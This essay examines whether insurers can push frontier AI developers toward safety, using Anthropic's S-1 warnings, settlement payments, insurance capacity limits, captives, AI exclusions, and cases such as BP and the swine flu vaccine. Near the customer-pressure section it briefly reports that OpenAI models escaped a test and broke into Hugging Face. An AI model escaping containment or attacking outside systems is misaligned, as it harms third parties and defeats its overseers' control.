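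According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Anthropic made a first payment of $450 million on 19 August 2026. A second payment of the same size is due by 25 September 2027, or 30 days after a qualifying funding event if that comes sooner.

The settlement became much easier to afford while Anthropic was paying it. Trout put Anthropic's revenue at about $2 billion a year in mid-2025, so $1.5 billion was roughly nine months' revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in that much about every eight days. A company that has just paid a record claim mostly by itself may well question how much insurance it needs.

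The case is an imperfect guide to a catastrophe, though. Anthropic knew who was suing it, could negotiate the amount, and got time to pay. Its customers had no particular reason to leave. After a serious accident, a developer might face thousands of claims at once while its revenue was falling.

### The warning in Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that an American company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic writes that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for a catastrophic AI-related incident, as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic adds that one insurer, or even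 the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm.

Companies list many unlikely dangers in these documents, partly so that investors cannot later complain that they were not warned. The warning therefore does not prove that an insurer turned Anthropic down. But some insurers took it seriously. The head of cyber insurance at Liberty called it "a signal", according to Sellers's *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"* (2026). In June 2026, OpenAI also applied to sell shares to the public, but it filed confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026), so investors could not check at the time whether it gave a similar warning.

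Anthropic's warning mentions both insurers' capacity and their expertise, and a developer can do more about a lack of expertise. It can let insurers inspect its systems and teach them how its safeguards work, and it might accept quite intrusive inspections in exchange for a policy. But if insurers lack capacity, even a perfect inspection may not get the developer enough cover.

Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, told the Financial Times that insurers in general did not have "enough capacity" for companies that provide AI models. He was especially worried that one mistake could cause many losses at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million because of an AI error. If the errors are unrelated, an insurer covering them all will pay about $10 million in a typical year and almost never more than $25 million. If the companies all use the same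 model and a fault in it hits them all at once, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other year. The average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer needs to have $1 billion available.

A broker makes money by arranging policies, so Kalinich had no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard they were to find.

### How much insurers can sell

Insurers sell other industries much larger policies than OpenAI's. Trout finds that the largest single property and liability policies, for customers such as airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions of dollars. Some companies have several large policies, and Trout puts the most that any one company can assemble at $20 billion, the ceiling on commercial cover used earlier.

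The ceiling on cover for AI catastrophes is probably much lower. After talking to insurers, Trout concluded that a few large companies specialising in unusual risks might sell a few hundred million dollars of it at a very high price. Trout expected developers to struggle to find cover much above $500 million. OpenAI's $300 million therefore looks more like a large share of what was on offer than a choice to buy very little.

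American property and liability insurers had a combined surplus, or assets beyond what they expected to owe, of about $1.1 trillion in 2023. A $20 billion policy would use less than 2 per cent of that surplus, but the surplus already backs the policies on every house, car, factory and hospital that these companies insure. Trout estimates the combined limits of existing policies from the rate on line, which is the yearly premium divided by the policy limit. If insurers collect about $0.9 trillion a year in premiums and the average rate on line is 2 to 3 per cent, those limits total $30 trillion to $45 trillion.

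Insurers have therefore promised roughly $27 to $41 for every dollar of surplus. This is safe only because most customers will not have a total loss in the same year. An AI disaster that hit a large part of the economy could cause losses under many kinds of policy at once, including those sold to the developer's customers. The $200 billion disaster in the earlier example would use up 18 per cent of the American surplus even if every insurer in the country shared it. Foreign insurers and reinsurers could add capital, but few would want to risk a large part of theirs on one developer. So Anthropic's statement about the whole industry is quite plausible.

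### What developers could pay themselves

The developers' finances have changed so quickly that figures from 2025 can be misleading. The newest detailed figures are Anthropic's, which come from its S-1 as reported by EconoTimes and by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, except for third-quarter revenue, which Mowshowitz takes from Bloomberg. The valuation from Anthropic's latest reported funding round comes from Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1, opening path to a possible trillion-dollar IPO*. OpenAI's figures are less complete. Its valuation comes from CBS News, its investor funds from The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, and its revenue and losses from Trout. The figures for the four large technology groups are also Trout's and date from mid-2025.

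| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds or assets | $131 billion on hand | About $60 billion from investors by October 2025, some of it probably spent | Net assets in the hundreds of billions |
| Revenue | $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, then $16.8 billion in the third quarter | $3.7 billion in 2024, with $13 billion projected for 2025 | Hundreds of billions a year |
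| Profit or loss | $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026, but cash flow of plus $3.9 billion | Loss of about $5 billion in 2024 | Highly profitable |
| Market value | About $965 billion | $852 billion in June 2026 | Low trillions |

The four large groups that Trout thought could survive a $20 billion claim could pay it from their sales revenue. Google DeepMind belongs with them because it is part of Alphabet, at least if Alphabet would pay DeepMind's debts. A $300 million policy is of very little financial use to such a company, since it equals well under 1 per cent of a year's revenue.

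Anthropic is harder to classify. Mowshowitz explains that its $80.7 billion loss came mainly from notes that investors could turn into shares. When the shares rose in value, so did the notes, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss even though no cash left the company. The same rise made its investors richer on paper, and AllMind notes that Amazon added $50.5 billion to the value of its Anthropic shares in one quarter. Anthropic's $131 billion in cash is a better measure of its ability to pay a claim than the loss is, and it is more than six times the largest amount of insurance that Trout thinks any company can buy.

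With $131 billion, Anthropic could probably pay a $20 billion claim at once, without the emergency fundraising that Trout thought it would need in 2025. But it has also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing, according to Mowshowitz. If an accident drove away customers and destroyed much of its revenue, the company might be unable to pay both its suppliers and the victims.

OpenAI's ability to pay depends more on investors. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, reports that the company had no debt and spent $46 million on buildings and equipment in a quarter. That is very little for a company of its kind, presumably because other companies own most of the computers it uses. Its main assets are its models, its name and its staff. Trout points out that these are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and that the staff can leave.

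A developer cannot pay a claim directly out of a valuation of $852 billion or $965 billion. The valuation is an estimate of what all its shares are worth, based on what investors paid for a few of them, and the company can turn it into cash only by selling new shares. At $965 billion, Anthropic could raise $20 billion by selling investors about 2 per cent of the company. If a disaster cut its value by 90 per cent, it would have to sell about 17 per cent to raise the same amount. That would be painful but possible, if investors were willing to buy shares in a company whose next claim might be even larger.

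The gap between valuation and income was even clearer at Elon Musk's xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Trout reports that investors valued it at $80 billion in March 2025, when its revenue was running at only about $100 million a year. Its best protection was Musk's fortune of about $374 billion. Musk might have used it to rescue xAI after a disaster, or he might have let the company fail.

### Insuring through a captive

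OpenAI also discussed preparing for large claims by setting aside investors' money and perhaps forming a captive insurer, according to Dey. A captive insurer has its own capital and accounts. Its owner pays it premiums, and it pays the owner's claims.

Suppose OpenAI put $2 billion into a captive. If OpenAI lost a $500 million lawsuit, the captive would pay, but the group would be $500 million poorer, just as it would be without the captive. If OpenAI lost a $5 billion lawsuit, the captive would run out of money and OpenAI would still owe $3 billion. The captive would mainly stop OpenAI from spending the $2 billion on computing before a claim arrived. That would help victims, but it would not give OpenAI an outside insurer to satisfy.

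Trout says large companies like captives because they avoid an ordinary insurer's profit margin and some of its paperwork, can write a policy to fit the owner's needs, and let the owner tell outsiders less about its business. Telling outsiders less removes one of the main ways an insurer can improve safety. A boiler inspector from the Hartford company could find a crack that the mill owner had missed or avoided looking for. A captive can hire a good inspector too, but the inspector's report goes to the company that owns the captive.

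Insurance regulators' solvency rules limit how much risk a captive can take with a given amount of capital. Trout thinks these rules are a weak substitute for market discipline. An ordinary insurer needs a good financial rating to attract customers, but a captive already has its customer and can accept a poor rating if its owner wants it to take more risk.

Trout cites a 2020 report, in connection with Alphabet's captive, that the company had turned to catastrophe bonds for earthquake insurance. Investors who buy a catastrophe bond receive interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. A captive can bring in outside money through such bonds or ordinary reinsurance, so the company that owns it does not always bear every loss itself.

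This gives outsiders a possible source of leverage. If a developer's captive needed $1 billion of reinsurance, the reinsurer could demand the same safety measures as any other insurer. But the captive would be looking for money in the same market where insurers had already found the developer's risks too large. The earthquake example also may not carry over to AI, because scientists have studied earthquakes for a long time and Alphabet's actions don't make them more likely.

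Microsoft's case shows that a state can restrict captives, so a company cannot always use its own subsidiary in place of an ordinary insurer. Trout cites a 2018 trade-press report that officials in Washington state were pursuing companies over "unlawful" captives after a settlement with Microsoft. The dispute was not about AI or safety.

Captives are also becoming more popular for the data centres that AI companies use. Naik (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth*, describes them as a form of self-insurance usually associated with mining, oil and other environmentally risky industries. International Business Times' *AI Data Centers Are Too Big to Insure* (2026) adds that the largest cloud-computing companies may start to bypass ordinary insurers, which are nervous about such large and unpredictable losses. This insurance covers buildings and equipment, not harm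 caused by an AI model, but it suggests that insurers may be losing customers even in the part of the AI business that most resembles a nineteenth-century boiler house.

### Refusing insurance and being unable to find it

A developer without insurance may not want it or may be unable to find it. Outsiders may not be able to tell which, but the reason matters a great deal for insurers' leverage.

Suppose a developer would pay up to $60 million a year for an extra $1 billion of cover. If insurers would sell it for $40 million, and no rival offered a better deal, the insurers could also demand safety measures costing up to $20 million a year. If insurers want $80 million because they know so little about the risk, there is no sale and they have no leverage. They could gain some later if better safety evidence would bring the price down to $50 million, because the developer would then be willing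 to spend up to $10 million a year to provide that evidence.

A richer developer might value the same policy at only $30 million because it could easily pay the loss itself. Better evidence would make the policy worth buying only if it brought the price below $30 million, and even then insurers would have little room to make demands. The first developer needs a willing insurer, but the richer one would need a reason to buy, such as a requirement from a law or a customer.

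In October 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had some insurance but could not get as much as they wanted, and were considering using their investors' money instead. Insurers might have sold them more at a high enough price, since they cover many unusual risks that way, but a price that no sensible customer would pay has the same effect as a refusal.

This shortage gives insurers little leverage, because they cannot threaten to withhold cover they already refuse to sell. Cancelling a $300 million policy would also be a weak threat, since OpenAI already has to plan for claims far larger than that.

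By late 2026, Anthropic had become somewhat more like the second developer. It could pay a $300 million loss from about two days' revenue, so it had little financial need for a small policy, the kind it could most easily buy. It might still have wanted $20 billion of cover to protect the cash it planned to spend on computing, and even more against a disaster that threatened its survival.

The people in control may want more cover than ordinary shareholders would. After the share sale, a company owned by Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, according to the S-1. If most of the founders' wealth is in Anthropic, they might pay extra for insurance, as the mill owner did. But people who have staked their fortunes on a new AI company are probably not unusually risk-averse.

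Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are closer to the second developer for almost any policy an insurer would sell them. If an insurer asked one of them to delay a valuable product, the company could usually drop the policy and pay its own losses.

### Whether insurers take more care with large policies

Even a $300 million policy might give an insurer reason to supervise a developer closely. People in the insurance business told Trout that policies above about $100 million get much more attention than smaller ones. The customer is important to the insurer, and one claim could spoil its results for the year. Large corporate customers may get detailed safety audits, a programme designed for their business and regular technical advice. Inspecting one company with a $300 million policy is also cheaper than inspecting 300 companies with $1 million policies. A handful of very large developers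 might therefore be easier to supervise than thousands of boiler owners.

But several insurers usually share a large programme of cover. If 20 of them took $15 million each, none would have as much as $100 million at stake in OpenAI. An insurer that paid for a thorough inspection alone would get only a twentieth of the savings. One insurer often takes the lead and sets terms for the rest, which reduces this problem. How insurers divided OpenAI's cover is not public.

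The premium also limits how much an insurer can spend on inspecting a developer. Trout reports that technology companies typically pay between 0.3 and 3 per cent of the policy limit each year for errors and omissions insurance. On a $300 million policy, that is between $900,000 and $9 million. If AI insurers spent half the premium on inspection, as boiler insurers did, they would have between $450,000 and $4.5 million a year for it. The higher figure could pay for a small team of specialists, but the lower one might pay for one or two, who would have to keep up with a company that was changing its models every few months.

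Trout says that insurers entering a new market often sell small policies, do limited research and wait to learn about the risk from claims. This is a reasonable way to learn about frequent small errors, such as a chatbot inventing a company's refund policy, but not about catastrophes, because the first claim may come from the disaster that the insurer was supposed to help prevent.

Cyber insurance is probably the closest recent comparison. The policy site EconoFact explains that judging a company's cyber risk can require deep technical knowledge and intrusive access to its internal systems. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the checks insurers would have needed to control risk as well as price it. Trout is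 more hopeful, because a few major insurers that sell large cyber policies have invested in detailed models and in services that prevent losses. Both views can be right, since an insurer may study a customer closely and offer good advice without being able to check whether the customer follows it.

Even an attentive insurer would have trouble getting a developer to take the most expensive precautions. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic may delay, restrict or cancel a model if tests show it needs more work, and that the company warns investors that doing so could harm its competitive position. Anthropic's revenue averaged $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. If a one-month delay cost it only 1 per cent of a month's revenue, it would lose $56 million, more than six times the highest premium in the calculation above. The threat of losing a $300 million policy could therefore justify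 the delay only if the policy were worth far more to Anthropic than it cost. The same threat might be enough to persuade Anthropic to spend $1 million fixing a security weakness, especially one that the inspector had found and its own staff had missed.

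## Pressure on developers through customers, lenders and directors

An insurer that can't make a developer run a safety test might get the developer's customers to demand one. Most businesses that use AI are much poorer than the companies that build it, and many would struggle to pay a large claim themselves, so they have more reason to want insurance than a developer like Anthropic does. Lenders who finance data centres and directors who could be sued personally also have reasons to want it.

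Suppose 1,000 companies each pay a developer $2 million a year, and each would lose $300,000 by moving to a rival. If their insurers offered a $50,000 discount to any company whose AI supplier had passed an outside audit, no company would move, and the developer could ignore the audit. If the insurers instead refused to cover AI losses unless the supplier had passed, and each company valued that cover at $400,000 more than it cost, all 1,000 would move to a rival that had passed. The developer would lose $2 billion a year in revenue, a far bigger threat than the cancellation of its own $300 million policy. But the threat fails if no rival has passed the audit, or if another insurer will cover the companies without it.

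Businesses seem to want the cover. CSIS cites a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, in which more than 90 per cent said they wanted insurance designed for AI risks and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for it. Respondents were not committing to buy, so the survey may overstate demand.

### What the new exclusions remove

Lawyers use the term "silent AI" for cover that older business policies provide for AI losses without saying so (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). The Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes the standard wording that most American general liability insurers start from. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

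*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of these AI exclusions. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 is for separate policies that cover harm from products and finished work. Its full text, in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), is one page long.

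All three exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a guide to the forms from the insurance agents' trade association Big "I", prints the definition, which covers any model trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". An insurer might argue that "responses" includes the output of a system that only sorts job applicants or flags faulty parts. The broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that the exclusion may apply even if AI was only one cause of a loss. If a builder used a chatbot to plan a crane's schedule and the operator then dropped a load, the insurer might refuse to pay even though the operator was also at fault.

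Some insurers have written still broader exclusions. CSIS quotes one from W. R. Berkley that excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover just because a plaintiff alleges that AI was used. Other insurers pay for AI losses under professional and cyber policies, but only up to a small part of the policy limit.

State regulators have rarely blocked insurers' requests to use AI exclusions. According to CSIS, more than 60 American insurers made such requests in 2026, and regulators approved over 80 per cent of those from large insurers' subsidiaries. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* puts approvals at just over 41 per cent and rejections at less than 1 per cent. The two counts probably cover different filings, and most of the remaining filings in the second were presumably still pending.

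Insurers that have permission to use an exclusion may not use it. According to CSIS, the insurer AIG obtained permission but said it had no current plans to act on it. A lawyer quoted by Jergler expected the real extent of exclusions to stay unclear until businesses renewed their policies, and Carrier Management (2026) quotes her prediction that insurers would rapidly add some version to most kinds of policy. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies and that most clients had not checked theirs. Businesses that don't know they have lost cover won't respond by making demands of their AI suppliers.

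A business that does know can buy specialist AI insurance, but CSIS puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. Among these insurers, Beazley asks customers how they manage AI before covering them, and Munich Re evaluated a mortgage-screening tool before insuring it. These checks are a first step towards the work of a boiler inspector, though a mortgage-screening tool is much easier to evaluate than a frontier model.

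### What customers can demand

Riedenstein (2025) argues in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* that if insurers stop covering AI, businesses will want proof that it is safe, and developers will have to supply it. The article cites cyber insurance, where nervous insurers helped make multi-factor authentication standard. But its examples for AI are steps that businesses using it can take without the developer's help, such as keeping a list of their AI systems, leaving important decisions to people and testing for bias.

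Insurers find it harder to inspect a developer through its customers. A mill owner could let an inspector look at the boiler, but a bank that rents access to a model cannot let its insurer see how the developer trained it. This may be why the insurer AXA XL sells an AI extension to companies that build or run their own generative models, but not to those that use outside services such as ChatGPT. CSIS also cites an analysis by the broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers could not properly evaluate the most capable models because developers restricted access to them.

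Customers have little bargaining power either. According to CSIS, large companies routinely accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from any other supplier, because only a handful of developers sell frontier models.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for example, make the customer responsible for judging whether the model's output suits its purpose. They generally limit Anthropic's liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits and lost data. A hospital that pays $200,000 a year could therefore recover no more than $200,000 after an error that cost it $50 million. Anthropic warrants that it has authority to sign the contract and that doing so will not break its own corporate rules, but not that the model is accurate. An injured patient, who has not signed the contract, could still try to sue Anthropic directly.

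The 12-month limit does not apply if an author sues a paying customer because a model's output infringes copyright. Anthropic's standard terms include an indemnity, a promise to pay what someone else owes, under which Anthropic will defend the case and pay the judgment. Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities. If the judgment against the hospital were $5 million, Anthropic would pay all of it. There are exceptions, for instance if the customer altered the output or should have known that its use was infringing. Customers also give Anthropic an uncapped indemnity for claims over the data they supply and over uses that break Anthropic's rules.

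CSIS finds that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google also indemnify customers against intellectual-property claims, but that these promises do not cover deaths, discrimination or cyberattacks. OpenAI began offering copyright protection to business customers in 2023, before ISO's exclusions existed, so the exclusions cannot have caused it. Competition for nervous customers is a more likely reason.

Anthropic's copyright indemnity also covers claims about the data it used to train its models. A developer that has promised to pay such claims without limit has a good reason to obtain its books lawfully, and an insurer that shared the cost could ask for records of where the books came from. This could change how developers train models, but it would do little about catastrophic risk, since a model trained entirely on licensed books could be just as good at breaking into computers.

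Under their contracts, developers therefore accept liability for one kind of harm and leave customers to bear most of the rest. It is less certain how many customers are uninsured for those other harms, because nobody knows how many policies now contain the exclusions. There is no well-documented case of a developer changing how it trains or releases a model because a customer's insurer insisted.

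That could change if customers cared enough. Mowshowitz lists data retention problems with Anthropic's Fable model among the reasons for a relatively weak third quarter, which suggests that customers can punish a developer for things that bother them. Customers are unlikely to be as bothered by a risk to strangers.

Third parties may also have no contract through which to press a developer. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI at the time, asked for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million worth of computing to defend against such attacks. OpenAI had not agreed to either request when CSIS wrote its account.

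### Proof of insurance

A customer can also require its supplier to carry insurance. According to CSIS, businesses routinely refuse suppliers that cannot prove they have the relevant cover. To show how powerful such a requirement can be, CSIS cites the 2012 decision by the United States and its European allies to cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports required that insurance, so the tankers could not unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

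Ports would turn away an uninsured tanker even if its owner was rich enough to pay for an oil spill. AI developers are in a much stronger position than tanker owners. Each has many customers and can do without one that asks for too much, while that customer has few other developers to choose from.

There are no public figures on how much general liability or cyber cover large customers require from frontier AI developers. Customers cannot usefully require more than developers can buy, which for OpenAI was at most about $300 million in 2025. If a bank required $10 million of cyber cover before signing a contract worth $50 million a year, Anthropic would probably buy the policy to win the contract, even though it has no financial need for it. This wouldn't give any one insurer much leverage, because many insurers can sell a policy that small, and Anthropic could choose one that asks few questions.

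A $10 million policy would also do almost nothing for the victims of a severe accident. In the earlier example of a $200 billion disaster, it would pay 0.005 per cent of the damage, and it might not pay at all. General liability policies may contain one of ISO's exclusions. Cyber policies may not cover what an AI agent does on its own if they define a "user" as only an employee or contractor. CSIS cites a review that drew on about 700 corporate security chiefs and advised them to check this definition. ISO was also drafting exclusions for AI agents by July 2026.

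Gallagher warns construction companies that an AI exclusion in their insurance could put them in breach of contracts or disqualify them from bidding for work. An AI supplier could face the same problem if a customer reads the supplier's policy carefully. But the supplier could satisfy that customer by finding a policy that lacks the exclusion, which would not necessarily require making its product safer.

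### Data-centre lenders

Data centre builders often borrow much of the money and offer the building and its equipment as security. A fire could destroy that security, so lenders normally require property insurance, as a mortgage lender does for a house. AI developers depend on these buildings even when they don't own them. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases.

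Suppose an owner needs an $8 billion loan to build a $10 billion data centre for a developer. The insurer will not cover the building until the owner spends $40 million on fire suppression and moves the backup batteries away from the servers. The lender will not release the money without the policy. If the owner refuses, the developer gets its computers late, which could easily cost the developer more than $40 million. The owner will therefore probably do the work and try to recover the cost through the rent.

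This is close to what the Hartford company did for boilers, and it is probably the strongest leverage insurers have over any part of the AI business. Unfortunately, it mostly concerns the building. A fire costs the property insurer the same whether the servers were running a harmless model or a dangerous one. Guards and locked server rooms can prevent both sabotage and the theft of a model, but a property insurer has no obvious reason to ask whether the developer tested the model before releasing it.

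The lender may even prefer that the developer not delay a profitable model, because it wants the developer to keep paying rent and a delay leaves the developer with less money to do so.

### Directors and officers

Directors' and officers' insurance pays when shareholders, regulators or others make claims against the people who run a company. It usually also reimburses the company for defending them, and at listed companies it often covers shareholders' claims against the company itself. Directors need the insurance most when the company is bankrupt or legally barred from paying on their behalf.

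Selling shares to the public makes such claims more likely, because many new investors can sue if the share price falls after a misleading statement. If Anthropic were worth $965 billion, a 10 per cent fall would cost its shareholders about $97 billion on paper. In *IPO hopefuls face a tougher test of AI claims and D&O limits* (Snape, 2026), a brokerage executive advises companies to have their cover assessed well before they go public.

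Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses rising costs for this insurance. The cost itself is unlikely to influence the company. Even if the premium rose by $20 million a year, Anthropic would earn the extra $20 million in under three hours at its third-quarter rate.

Losing directors' cover would matter more, because directors are not as rich as the company. A director with ordinary savings would take a large personal risk by serving without insurance. Anthropic says in its prospectus that a trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally has the authority to choose a majority of the board. If every insurer refused to cover the board, Anthropic might struggle to recruit directors, who have the power to delay a model.

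These insurers mainly want accurate disclosure from a developer. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that directors' policies may cover shareholders' claims that a company overstated what its AI could do. An insurer can reduce that risk by asking what evidence supports the company's statements and who checks them. The company can often satisfy the insurer by changing the statement without changing the model. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic already warns investors that people might get around its safeguards, and that its most capable models could help someone trying to obtain dangerous weapons. Those warnings don't make the models less dangerous, but they make it harder for a shareholder to claim later that Anthropic hid the danger.

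Disclosure could influence releases if a developer made firm promises. If it told investors that it completed a particular set of tests before every release, skipping them would make the statement false, so the directors' insurer would have a reason to insist on the tests. Developers can avoid this by promising less, as Anthropic does by telling investors only that it may delay or restrict a model. Baker and Swedloff found that directors' insurers offer no discounts for specific precautions, which is another reason not to expect much from these insurers.

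These insurers also pay mainly for shareholders' losses, so harm to strangers matters to them mostly when it lowers the share price or leads to claims against directors. They might worry about lawsuits over a delayed model as well as a dangerous release. Anthropic's directors should be somewhat safer from lawsuits over delay, because the company is a public benefit corporation and the law requires them to weigh the interests of people affected by its conduct as well as those of shareholders.

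## Case histories of large firms that could refuse insurance

In the early 1990s the oil company BP decided to stop insuring most of its larger losses. It could pay for them itself, as a rich AI developer could today, and was largely free to choose. Other big customers also had choices. American corporations could choose among insurers for their directors' liability, drug companies could refuse to supply a vaccine, and mill owners and law firms could leave their mutual insurers. Insurers greatly changed how some of these customers behaved and had hardly any effect on others.

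### BP

Most big oil companies, including BP, used to pay small losses themselves and insure large ones. *Corporate Insurance Strategy* (Doherty and Smith 2020, a reprint of their 1993 article) explains why BP decided to insure small losses and bear large ones itself. Its shareholders and bondholders could diversify, so they didn't need an insurer to bear a large loss. BP mainly wanted insurers to help assess and monitor its smaller risks and process claims, which they did better than BP could.

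BP was better placed than insurers to bear large losses. It had more expertise in its specialised operations than they had, and more money than they would risk on one customer. Doherty and Smith add that insurers would have recovered any big payment by charging BP more afterwards, so the payment would in effect have been a loan. Suppose BP paid $50 million a year for $500 million of cover and then lost the whole $500 million. If the insurer raised the premium to $160 million for the next five years, BP would pay an extra $550 million.

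BP could reject an insurer's terms for a large risk and go uninsured. Insurers kept some influence over small accidents, where their advice was most useful to BP, but lost whatever influence they had over the disasters that could most harm other people.

In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. Insurance Insider's *BP's strategy will limit industry bill* reported the following week that BP would bear most of the liabilities because it self-insured. Five years later an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and caused a major oil spill. BP again paid most of the cost, which exceeded $60 billion, and its two partners in the well contributed about $5 billion in settlements. BP also tried to claim on $750 million of liability insurance carried by Transocean, the rig's owner, but the Texas Supreme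 Court ruled against it in 2015.

Insurers could not have paid for most of the spill's $60 billion cost even if BP had wanted them to. Trout thinks $20 billion is the most cover any company can assemble, which would have left BP and its partners to pay the other $40 billion. Doherty and Smith were right to expect that insurers' capacity for such losses would stay limited.

It is harder to say whether insurers would have made BP safer. BP expected to pay for its own disasters, yet it had two in about five years, which suggests that a developer rich enough to pay for a catastrophe may not avoid one. But BP might have had the same accidents with an insurer, especially if the insurer's engineers knew less about deep-water drilling than BP's did. To find out, someone would have to compare BP with similar oil companies that insured their large losses.

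### Directors' and officers' insurers

BP gave up much of its cover, but large American companies keep buying insurance for their directors and officers. *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk* (Baker and Griffith 2007) cites a 2005 survey in which every public company that responded had this insurance, although companies chose whether to respond. If selling a policy were enough to give an insurer influence, these insurers should have had a lot of influence over the companies they covered.

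Baker and Griffith (2006), in *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, give three reasons economists would expect directors' insurers to supervise their customers. Supervision would help insurers control moral hazard and give shareholders an outsider to watch the managers. Insurers would also be more credible supervisors than consultants, because their own money would be at stake.

For the 2007 study, Baker and Griffith interviewed 41 specialists between late 2004 and early 2006 about what insurers did. They included 21 underwriters (who decide whom to insure and at what price) from 14 insurers. The others were actuaries, brokers, lawyers, claims specialists and the managers who bought insurance for public companies.

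Before selling a policy, underwriters looked closely at how a company was run. They cared more about its culture and the character of its managers than about formal matters such as board structure, and they tried to charge badly run companies more. After the sale, Baker and Griffith found, insurers did not monitor how the company was run or manage the cost of defending it when shareholders sued.

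Premiums for this insurance probably had little effect either, since Baker and Swedloff found that they vary only modestly with risk. The D&O Diary's *Why Aren't D & O Insurers Better Corporate Governance Monitors?* (2006), a practitioner's response to the research, adds that a company's size and industry almost always affect the premium more than its governance does. Suppose a company with a yearly profit of $1 billion pays $2 million for its policy. A 20 per cent discount for better governance would save it $400,000, or 0.04 per cent of its profit, which would hardly persuade a chief executive to give up control of the board.

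*Failed Governance* (2018), a review essay on Baker and Griffith's later book, interprets the book as finding that premiums did not vary with risk at all. That seems to conflict with the 2007 study, but underwriters may have tried to price by risk and produced only small differences in premiums.

Baker and Griffith attribute the lack of supervision at least partly to who buys the policy. Managers choose it, but shareholders pay for it. The managers want protection from lawsuits and have little reason to pick an insurer that would watch them closely. A mill owner who let in the boiler inspector was protecting his own building and possibly his life, whereas a chief executive who accepts a strict insurer is mostly protecting other people's money and has to put up with the supervision personally.

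Verstein (2022) also blames the way companies buy this insurance, arguing that insurers could do more to reduce risk if customers switched more readily. Switching is costly, and the managers who would have to arrange it may not share the shareholders' interests, so an insurer that developed an excellent supervision service might win few customers with it. Competition can let rivals undercut a strict insurer, but a strict insurer also needs it to attract customers from lax ones.

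When Baker and Griffith studied the market, two insurers, AIG and Chubb, collected more than half the premiums for primary cover, the first layer of insurance to pay a claim. They still did not supervise their customers, so having only a few large insurers is evidently not enough to ensure supervision.

Directors' insurers may behave differently when a risk threatens their own finances. Miazad (2024) interviewed industry experts and reports that these insurers have begun to monitor how companies manage climate risk. Miazad argues that they do so because climate change, unlike ordinary bad management, threatens the finances of the whole insurance industry. Insurers might see AI the same way if they feared that one failure could cause claims under thousands of policies. But asking a company how it manages a risk does not necessarily get it to change.

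Baker and Griffith acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is. They also found their interviewees through referrals, so they may have heard from people with similar views. Still, underwriters had no obvious reason to hide any supervision they provided, since it would have made their product look better.

### The 1976 swine flu vaccine

In 1976 American insurers held up a national vaccination programme by refusing to cover the large drug companies asked to make the vaccine. After soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught swine flu early that year, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The government asked four companies to make 200 million doses.

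Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) report in *Liability*, a chapter of their history of the programme, that on 8 April the main insurer of Merck, one of the four manufacturers, told the company that cover was not feasible "at virtually any price". On 25 June the insurers' trade association told health officials that all four would lose their existing cover at the end of the month. One senior official laughed wryly at the news, and another could not believe it.

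The insurers worried more about lawsuits than about the vaccine itself. In 1974 an appeals court had upheld an award of $200,000 to a baby who caught polio after taking a vaccine made by Wyeth, although experts had testified that the vaccine was not the cause. Under their usual contracts, insurers had to pay for the manufacturers' defence however many people sued. If 200 million people had been vaccinated, one in every thousand had made a claim, and each claim had cost $500 to investigate and reject, the insurers would have spent $100 million without paying any compensation. They had no experience of a programme this large, and feared that an election-year campaign led by the president would make people angrier and more likely to sue.

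The insurers therefore had no safety measure to demand. A manufacturer could perhaps have made the vaccine a little purer, but it could not have stopped millions of people from blaming the vaccine for illnesses they would have had anyway.

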